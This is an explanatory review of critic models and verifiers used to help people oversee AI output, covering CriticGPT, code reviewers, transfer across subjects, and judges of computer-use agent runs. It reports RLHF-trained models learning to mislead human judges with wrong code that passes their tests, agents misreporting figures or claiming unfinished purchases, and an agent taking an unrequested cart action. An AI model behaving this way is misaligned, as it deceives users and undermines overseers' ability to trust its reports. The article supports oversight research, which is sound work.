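# Critic models for agent trajectories, mathematical proofs and long-form factual claims

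## What a critic model does and what it achieved on code

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer, usually an answer from another model, and writes down the errors it finds. The resulting text, the critique, names a place in the work and explains what is wrong there, so that a person can go to that place and look. Critics belong to the wider group of verifiers, which are models or programs that return a verdict or a score on a piece of work, with or without an explanation. (A program that runs some tests and prints "fail" is a verifier. It is not a critic, because it leaves the reader to find the fault.)

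Researchers study critics as one approach to scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge alone. OpenAI gave the first large demonstration in 2024, using short pieces of code. Researchers have since tried critics on the recorded actions of AI agents, written mathematical proofs, and long answers full of factual claims, all of which are harder to check.

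### Why human ratings fall short

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the assistant's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant until its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards whatever raters approve of, so if they cannot see a bug, an answer with the bug scores as high as one without it.

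In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write Python programs, and hired people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could check the judgments. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. The programmers approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. In question answering, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under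 one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another.

The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

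The programming result needs a qualification because the reward pushed fairly directly toward code that passes simple tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as one judge's verdicts did with another's (0.59 versus 0.63). The objection doesn't apply to the question-answering experiments, which used reward models fitted to human judgments. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, wrong outputs fooled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

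A critic could narrow the gap because finding an error takes a search through the whole answer, while confirming one that somebody has already pointed out may take only a minute. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The task was to write a Python function that opens files but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code expanded the path to its full form and checked whether it began with "/safedir". This looks right and works on ordinary inputs, but the critic quoted the line and objected that it would also accept a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old". A rater who had missed the problem can now test the objection with a single input.

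### Training CriticGPT

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) introduced trained critics for summaries. McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, later trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, using RLHF, the same procedure whose weakness they hoped to repair. This is circular, because raters who cannot see a bug in some code also cannot tell that a critique of the code has missed it.

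The team had contractors plant bugs in answers that ChatGPT had written. The contractors edited the code to introduce a subtle fault, then described the fault as if they had caught it in review. In one case, the original code built a list of *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but produces *n* references to the same list, so a change to one appears in all. The team asked contractors to test each planted bug against an existing critic and keep it only if the critic missed it at least once in three tries. The team did not enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably subtler.

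The same contractor then compared four critiques of the doctored code side by side, without knowing their sources. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall relative to the others. The team fitted a reward model to the overall rankings, then used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

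The planted bugs mattered a good deal. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although the team used GPT-4 as the grader for this test and did not repeat it with people.

One problem remained after training. The more complaints a critique contains, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. The team handled this with a search at the moment of writing, which they named Force Sampling Beam Search. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the answer, then samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote a further passage, and samples four continuations of each. After four such rounds it has 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate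 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × (number of quoted passages).

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which cover more possible bugs but make more false complaints. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique, and used the setting with four for most results. An operator can change λ without retraining anything. McAleese and colleagues say they did not know which setting would be best for training a better coding model.

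### What CriticGPT achieved

The team tested the critic on planted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs, which were clear faults that an earlier rater had found in code written by ChatGPT. Natural bugs are more like the ones the critic is meant to catch, but they tend to be milder and easier to find, since a person had already caught each one. For comparison, paid reviewers wrote critiques of the same code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each example.

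Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, as did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, though by a smaller margin. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to the shortness of their reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also acknowledge that better reviewers surely exist. The reviewers were people OpenAI paid to check such code, so the comparison is relevant to RLHF but is weak evidence about experts.

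(A second figure of 63% circulates. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement, gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT as a critic, also on natural bugs. The two results happen to coincide.)

The critic invented problems much more often than people did. To test whether people could remove these, the team gave some reviewers a form filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often deleted comments, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of unaided reviewers, and contractors preferred them in 60% of comparisons. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own critiques, but more than those of people working alone. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as the critic alone.

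All of these results count bugs caught or preferences between critiques, which do not directly measure whether a rater reaches the right verdict. The team tested that on hard programming-contest problems, using pairs of solutions where a test suite had already established which one was correct. Contractors saw both solutions, with a critique of each, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled a great many solutions to find pairs hard enough to test people, but only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search. That may well be the reason, but the most direct test of the idea still gave a negative result, on the kind of problem where raters most need help.

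The team listed further limits. The code was short (the doctored answers averaged about 400 tokens, or word fragments) and never spanned several files. Each error was in one place that a critic could quote, whereas real faults can spread across many lines and be hard to explain simply. The team also never tested whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better coding model, because that would have required two full rounds of RLHF, one with the critic and one without, which they judged too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but noted that this may not hold because a critic can introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

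### Code critics since 2024

Reviewers descended from this work are now in everyday use, in a rather different form. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later code reviewer and notes that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". A model that could read the whole code repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. Special training improved it further.

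They also argue that a checker for training and a reviewer for people need opposite settings. During training, a missed bug is worse than a needless objection, so an over-sensitive checker is acceptable. A human engineer who gets too many needless objections stops reading them. For that reader, a comment should appear only if it is worth more than it costs, and Trębacz and colleagues write its expected value as

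P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

By this formula, a correct comment about a typo in a private notebook can have negative value. The team accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer bad comments. Engineers changed the code in response to about 53% of the comments, which is encouraging but only rough evidence that the comments were right.

Figures from December 2026 show how two current models performed as code reviewers when GitHub tested them on the benchmark that *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) had introduced two months earlier. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the benchmark contains 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, and the two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best arrangement with a single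 model. These changes are far closer to working software than CriticGPT's snippets. Of GitHub's three review products, the one with the most reliable comments was right about 75% of the time and caught an estimated 61% of issues.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A critic misses an error when it passes flawed work and raises a false alarm when it flags sound work. The missed-error rate is the share of flawed pieces that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces that it flags.

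Different authors use "false positive" in opposite senses, and the meaning of "false negative" reverses accordingly. Wen and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positives are wrong programs that people accepted. In ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, an article about a code reviewer from the AI company Anthropic, false positives are reported bugs that are not real. A low false positive rate can therefore mean either that a critic misses few errors or that it raises few false alarms.

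It can also be unclear what a rate is a share of. GitHub's 75% is precision, the share of comments that were right, and it depends on how common errors are. Suppose a critic examines 1,000 steps, 10 of which contain an error. It catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 sound steps, or about 20. The false-alarm rate is only 2%, yet fewer than a third of the critic's 28 flags are correct. Anthropic claims that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, which is a different measure because it counts only the mistakes that an engineer noticed and bothered to mark.

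Many tasks have no answer key, and there researchers compare a critic's verdicts with those of human judges. Raw agreement can flatter the critic. If two judges each pass 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read any of it. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

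A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges with the pass rates above agreed on 91% of cases, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Length makes false alarms much harder to control. Take a critic that checks an answer step by step and wrongly flags a sound step 2% of the time. On a single step that is a good record. On a flawless piece of work with 50 steps, the chance that the critic flags none of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36, if the mistakes are independent. So the chance of at least one false alarm is

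1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 200 steps. To keep that risk down to 5% over 50 steps, the critic would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, twenty times lower. These figures are approximate because a critic's errors are not fully independent. A critic that misunderstands the task may flag a dozen steps for the same bad reason, which concentrates false alarms in fewer pieces of work. Still, the calculation explains why a critic that does well on a 20-line function can be useless on a long record if a single flag is grounds for rejection.

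Designers can require more evidence before a critic flags a problem. GitHub's cheapest review product, for example, runs four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them report the same issue. This removes many false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer saw.

### What changes outside code

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which works when the error is in that passage. In longer work, an error may not have a single location, so the critic has to consider the whole piece. For example, an agent that misreads a request at the start can carry out every later action competently and still deliver the wrong thing. Similarly, two steps in a proof may each look fine but rely on incompatible assumptions.

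The evidence a critic needs may also be outside the text it reviews. This already happens on a small scale in code review. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing, and a second reviewer dropped the warning after finding another file that handled the case. For an agent's work, the deciding evidence may be the state of a website or database after the agent finishes. For a biography, it is in other documents, which someone has to find and which may contradict each other.

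McAleese and colleagues chose code for their critic partly because people can more easily settle whether an alleged bug is real and important. Training methods rely on the same advantage. *ExecuCritic* (2026), for example, trains a coding model with the help of a critic and ties the critic's rewards to what happens when the code runs. Compared with training a coding model alone, it lowered the rate of all seven types of error studied, by as much as 34% for faulty imports and calls to outside libraries. But it needs an executable test for every training problem, and according to the paper, even writing documentation or tidying existing code would require a substitute. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose or a page of historical claims usually can't be checked by running a program, so a person or another model has to decide whether the critic's complaint is right.

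## Tests of critics on tasks they were not trained for

Most training data for critics comes from code and mathematics, where errors are easiest to confirm. If a critic trained on this data could also find errors in a legal argument or in an agent's dealings with a customer, developers could avoid much expensive expert labelling. Researchers use "transfer" to mean good performance on a kind of task that was left out of training. The evidence suggests that critics transfer partially, mostly between closely related subjects. But few studies have measured how many errors a critic finds in the new subject, and even fewer have involved people.

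Trained critics were first used outside code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. On summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. But the team trained and tested this critic on the same kind of summary, and trained separate models for four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. These experiments therefore did not show whether a critic can transfer to tasks it was not trained for.

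### CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had passed

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code, whereas CriticGPT had learned from critiques of Python. The team sampled one critique per answer, using the version of the critic without the search step. When a critique flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Separately, second contractors rated "flawless" answers without any critique and gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of them.

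The two percentages are shares of different sets of answers, so they do not show a fourfold improvement. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, confirmed problems would make up 0.25 × 0.24 = 6% of the whole set, the same share that the unaided contractors found. The critic would still have been useful, since nobody would have had to reread the other three quarters. If it flagged half, confirmed problems would make up 12%. McAleese and colleagues do not report the share of answers flagged.

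The reviewers had also read the critique before deciding. Some of them probably noticed a real fault they would have missed otherwise. Others may have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing, or given a small fault more weight because the critique had pointed it out. The trial had no answer key to tell these cases apart. A better trial would give the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, show the critiques to only one group, and have experts settle the disagreements.

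It's also unclear where the skill came from. CriticGPT started as a GPT-4 model, which had already learned a great deal about ordinary prose before OpenAI trained it to criticise code. The team did not report how plain ChatGPT would have done on the same answers, or separate the code answers from the rest. The trial does support the more practical claim that a critic trained on code found hundreds of errors in data that a rater had passed, though it also raised about three other flags for each serious problem. The team could improve that ratio by starting with the critiques that its reward model scored highest, which raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of invented ones.

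### How well general models find errors in different subjects

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, did not train a critic. They asked eight general-purpose models to find errors in several subjects, which is a way to see whether fault-finding is one skill or many. Their collection has five datasets:

- **Medicine:** 222 model-written answers to medical exam questions, chosen because models get them wrong. Clinicians judged each answer and described the errors, all of which arose naturally.
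- **Science:** 382 step-by-step solutions to very hard science questions. Half are flawed, and experts wrote the flawed ones on purpose.
- **Mathematics:** 190 model-written solutions to problems that apply a theorem, half of them flawed.
- **Coding:** 1,266 model-written arguments for or against a proposed program, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the bad arguments.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** 40, 212 and 120 model-written answers respectively. (Lojban is a constructed language with few speakers.) Experts marked each sentence as correct or flawed and explained the flaws.

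People reviewed the flaws that models had planted on request and sometimes rewrote them. The researchers dropped items that the experts considered ambiguous, and the counts above exclude them.

Each model had to give a verdict of correct or flawed and name any error. A Claude model judged whether the named error matched the expert's. The table shows the best model's score on each task, next to a baseline. Verdict scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the work the model passed that was sound) and recall (the share of sound work that it passed). The other columns give the share of flawed items for which the model named the right error.

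| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, baseline | Error named, best model | Error named, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Science | 0.799 | – | 69.1% | 78.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.872 | – | 87.4% | 90.5% |
| Programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict for wrong reasons | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |
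| Law, by sentence | 0.901 | 0.907 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.903 | 0.921 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.936 | 0.940 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The baselines vary in strength. In medicine the baseline is one clinician, and in surgery it is a majority vote of three, which may be why people appear to do so much better in surgery. Science and mathematics have no human baseline. Instead, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 both the flawed solution and the correct one and asked it to describe the first error. In science, o3 with this help scored about nine points higher than the best unaided model, so the models were missing errors they could find when given the correct solution.

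The verdict scores are also hard to compare across datasets, because the share of sound work varies. A judge that passed everything would get an F1 score of about 0.44 in medicine, 0.67 in science and 0.81 in surgery. Compared with these baselines, the 0.80 in science is poor, and the 0.94 in medicine is a much stronger result than the 0.94 in surgery.

The models' ranking varied by subject. Overall, o3 was the strongest. It led in medicine, science and coding, and was the only model to match the expert on Lojban. Claude models were strong at naming errors in law, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did very badly there, but the law set is small. Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini swapped ranks between coding and science. Llama 3.3 70B was often the weakest.

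On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at saying what the error was. The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts often disagreed about those arguments, so unreliable labels may explain part of the models' poor performance.

Recchia and colleagues warn that planted flaws may differ from the ones a deceptive model would produce, and that the Claude grader may favour certain styles of explanation. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so the scores no longer show what AI can do. The uneven results across subjects are more useful to anyone who plans to test a critic on code and use it elsewhere.

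### Critics trained in one subject and tested in another

The clearest figures on transfer come from step checkers, verifiers that score each step of a solution without explaining the score. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers trained on mathematics using college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The simplest way to choose an answer is by majority vote, and a checker can improve on this by weighting each solution's vote by the lowest score among its steps.

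The better of two mathematics checkers added 4.8 percentage points to the accuracy of the plain vote in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry. In law, philosophy, biology and history it added between 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is less than one question at about 150 questions per subject. Zeng and colleagues then trained a checker on solutions from all 14 subjects. Because its training included law, it added 7.9 points there, compared with 1.3 for the mathematics checker in that comparison.

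*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a checker that learns to judge whether each step follows from the one before, on the theory that a bad inference looks much the same in any subject. Across nine subjects far from mathematics, it improved on the plain vote by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and 0.5 for mathematics checkers. It had also trained on material from all the subjects, so better evidence of transfer is that a version trained on a single non-mathematical subject still outscored VersaPRM. In mathematics, however, the full version scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

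Critics that write out their objections show a similar decline. In *RefCritic* (2025), a critic trained on mathematics commented on a model's solutions to coding problems, and the model then revised them, raising its accuracy from 51.0% to 54.1%. The same critic before training raised accuracy to 52.4%, so the mathematics training accounts for a little over half of the gain. On hard science questions, the trained critic raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%, though the untrained critic lowered it to 57.7%. The critic in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also transferred from mathematics to science, and a version trained on science did better on science while remaining competitive in mathematics.

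*CritICL* (2026) suggests why transfer is partial. Its method gives a model stored critiques of earlier failures. On mathematics problems, the model averaged 59.7% with critiques from mathematics and 58.4% with critiques from science questions. Unfounded assumptions, forgotten constraints and skipped steps occur in both subjects, so a warning about them is useful in either. Misapplied formulas and confused scientific concepts are more subject-specific.

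Critics of agents have also been useful on new tasks. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) was trained only on records of agents fixing Python code. On problems in nine other programming languages, it raised the solve rates of two agents by 2.0 percentage points each, from 9.7% and 1.3%. On Python problems, it raised solve rates by an average of 5.1 points.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tested critics on tasks less like the ones they were trained for. They trained a small critic, Caddie, to advise an agent that answered questions by combining facts from several passages. One version was trained with the passages supplied, and success on that task rose from 21.6% to 46.9%. The other was trained with an agent that had to search Wikipedia, and success on that task rose from 10.4% to 21.1%. They then tested both versions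 on web research and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, each with a small agent and a larger one.

The Wikipedia version raised average success in all six combinations, by 1.0 to 7.8 points. The version trained on supplied passages raised it in five, but lowered the larger agent's success at web research from 48.8% to 44.5%. A much larger model, Kimi K3, acting as critic without special training, had more extreme effects. It raised the larger agent's success at customer service for the shop from 50.3% to 59.7%, a bigger gain than either version of Caddie produced, but lowered it for the airline from 74.4% to 62.5%. The tests were small (64 research tasks, 40 for the shop and 20 for the airline, with eight attempts at each), so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

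### What a fair test of transfer needs

A fair test must use the same critic in the subject it was trained on and the new one, with no further training in between. The best results in law and history do not meet this condition. The test should also include the same model before critic training, since the untrained critic in *RefCritic* produced almost half of the gain on coding. If a team has trained several versions, it should choose one before seeing the new task. Looking only at the better version of Caddie would have hidden the loss at web research.

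The measure of error also has to stay the same. Most of these studies report how much the final answers improved, which depends on how much room there was for improvement and on how well the other model revises. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic raised accuracy by 2.0 points on familiar mathematics problems and by 8.75 points on a less familiar set that included physics and finance. But its verdicts were right 93% of the time on the familiar problems and only 51% of the time on the less familiar ones. Only 22% of the original answers to the less familiar problems were correct, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78% of the time. Counting missed errors in flawed answers and false alarms on correct ones would have revealed how poorly the critic judged the less familiar problems.

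These tests should use errors that models make on their own. In McAleese and colleagues' work on code, the version of CriticGPT without the search compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If researchers plant similar flaws in a new subject, such a critic could appear to transfer well but miss many of the errors that occur in practice. Natural errors are harder to use because somebody has to find them first, ideally several experts who have not seen the critic's output.

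Finally, since critics are supposed to help people judge, the test should compare a person alone, the critic alone, and the two together on the same items. On code, the results for people alone and the critic alone would not have predicted how reviewers did with CriticGPT's help. Recchia and colleagues tested people alone and models alone in several subjects, but not the two working together. The cross-subject training studies measured only what models did with the critiques. CriticGPT's trial on "flawless" answers did give people critiques on tasks other than code, but the aided and unaided reviewers saw different sets of answers.

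## Judging whether an agent completed its task

Besides writing text, an AI agent may click through a shop's website, edit a spreadsheet or cancel a customer's flight. Its trajectory is the full record of its messages, actions and tool calls during a run, along with whatever the environment returned. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, much of that record is screenshots, and a long run can have hundreds. A verifier has to decide from the record whether the agent did what the user asked.

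The agent's own report is unreliable. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opened a research paper reporting a gain of 2.8% on a captioning measure, then told the user that the gain was 6.2%. To catch this error, a reader has to compare the answer with the screenshot that shows the correct figure. The last screen can also mislead, for instance if it shows an edit that the agent never saved. Other runs fail through no fault of the agent, because a product is out of stock or a website requires a password that the user never supplied.

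The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, makes two separate judgments of each run. The outcome judgment is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process judgment rates how well the agent carried out the steps, given what it could control. The system also gives a written reason for the points it deducts.

### How the Universal Verifier works

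In one of the team's examples, a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. Before it receives any of the run, the verifier uses the request alone to write a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. Here the criteria were to identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase, stopping before any step that would commit the user.

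The verifier first scores the agent on these criteria using only the text record of its actions. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. This way, it can still use a decisive screenshot from the middle of a long run, and no single prompt has to hold every screenshot. The verifier notes what each selected screenshot shows, checks the rubric's assumptions against them, and scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's text, the screenshot takes precedence. In the face-wash run, the agent lost a point because it had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

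A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, since no rubric can list every way a task might go wrong. In another run, a user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Finally, the verifier decides the outcome and lists the failures it found, with the steps where they occurred. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, most of which can run in parallel.

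The process score is

points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. Suppose the three face-wash criteria carry 3, 3 and 4 points, and Amazon demands a login that the user never supplied. An agent that found the right product, met the login wall and clearly reported it earns all 10 points, for a process score of 1. The outcome is still a failure, because the user has no face wash. An agent that met the same wall but announced that the product was in the cart would lose the last 4 points. Its score of 0.6 falls below 0.8, the level that Rosset and colleagues count as a process success.

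Both judgments matter for training. Rewarding only outcomes would punish the first agent for something it could not control, while rewarding only process would count runs that left the user with nothing as successes.

### Writing a fair rubric

Rosset and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the verifier's gains in agreement with people during development came from better rubrics. Their early rubrics often added requirements that the user had never stated. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs, so an agent that had done the job scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the invented criteria, the agent scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

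Another problem was that an agent could lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved rubric deducts points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer. Some criteria also apply only under certain conditions. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no such flight exists, the verifier drops the seat criterion from the score.

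When a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, the criteria tended to fit what the agent had done. Writing the rubric first prevents this.

A developer can also derive a rubric automatically from runs with known outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this with a small judge model in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. With the derived rubric, the judge passed 11.5% of failed customer-service runs, compared with 17.3% with a general-purpose rubric. However, the difference is only three runs, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite their verifier's prompts from scratch. In about a day, the agent reached roughly 70% of the level of agreement with people that their own expert had reached in three weeks. The agent mostly made small fixes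 for individual cases, while the expert drew general rules from them, such as separating trivial complaints from critical failures.

### Agreement with people

To test the verifier, the team built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106. The team compared the Universal Verifier with judges from two existing projects. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge receives the record of actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, which may be false.

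The table gives results for the outcome judgment, with missed failures as a share of failed runs and false alarms as a share of successful ones.

| Verifier and model | Kappa, Microsoft | Missed failures | False alarms | Kappa, Browserbase | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
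| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier misses very few failures, but it rejects about a third of the successes. That may suit a developer selecting runs for training, but it makes the verifier a poor way to estimate how often an agent succeeds. On the WebVoyager benchmark, for example, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the standard judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. Given the error rates of both, the true rate is probably between the two.

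The other two judges originally ran on weaker models, so Rosset and colleagues also tested them with GPT-5.2. With it, the judges missed far fewer failures but raised more false alarms, and neither reached the Universal Verifier's kappa. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's design explains its advantage. Tests of the Universal Verifier on weaker models only partly support this. On the Microsoft runs, it reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o and 0.59 with o4-mini, well above the other judges' scores with the same models. But it missed 36% of failures with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini, so its near-zero miss rate depends on the stronger model as well as the design.

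The Microsoft results are also somewhat inflated, since the team refined the verifier on those same runs. The Browserbase runs should be a more independent test, but their labels introduce a different complication.

### What happened when annotators saw the verdict

After practising on ten runs with known answers, the Browserbase annotators judged each run in two stages. First, at least two of them examined the run independently, using the task, the trajectory and the verifier's rubric, but no scores. After recording their judgments, they read the verifier's verdict and rubric scores and said whether they agreed.

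The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, or 16.6% of the total. They switched 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success, all in line with the verifier. In the remaining case, an annotator switched to success although the verifier had labeled the run a failure. The annotators also changed 25 process judgments, 24 of them toward the verifier's judgment.

Kappa between the verifier and the annotators' majority outcome labels rose from 0.39 in the first stage to 0.63 in the second. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that annotators considered successful in the first stage and 35% in the second. The published rates imply that annotators counted 29 of the 106 runs as successes in the first stage and 17 in the second.

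The Browserbase columns in the table use the second set of labels, which undermines the team's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Two annotators working alone agreed with a kappa of 0.57. The verifier's 0.58 is similar, but it measures agreement with people who had already read the verdict. Against their independent judgments, its kappa was only 0.39. The comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge on these runs is also biased toward the Universal Verifier, because only its verdicts had influenced the labels.

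Still, some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters properly, and the annotator initially gave it credit, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. In another, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never passed it on to the user. Anyone can confirm these errors from the record. The expert labels in AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark of 1,302 web-agent runs, also appear to miss failures. An expert on the Microsoft team re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures.

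As with CriticGPT's trial on "flawless" answers, the study cannot distinguish real corrections from misplaced trust. Two annotators of the same run agreed on the outcome 82.5% of the time after reading the verdict, up from 79.6% before. Agreement would have been close to 100% if everyone had simply adopted the verdict, so the annotators did not defer completely. Measuring over-reliance would have required including some wrong verdicts and checking how often annotators accepted them.

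### Inspecting the application itself

A recording contains only what the agent displayed. If an agent is asked to write a note, the last screenshot may show the text even though the note hasn't been saved. A verifier with access to the device can open the file to check that it was saved.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong. After the agent finishes, the verifier finds out which apps are on the machine, where they store files and how their databases are laid out, and only then writes its rubric. This is a different trade-off from the Universal Verifier's. Knowing the application helps the verifier look in the right place, but it could also lead it to adopt requirements that the user never set. *VeriCUA* guards against this by allowing a mandatory criterion only if the instruction itself justifies it.

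VeriCUA then chooses checks one at a time, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a fresh screenshot. It can use the agent's own statements to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but two separate checks must contradict the requirement before VeriCUA declares it unmet. If no requirement is clearly unmet but a mandatory one remains unsettled, VeriCUA abstains.

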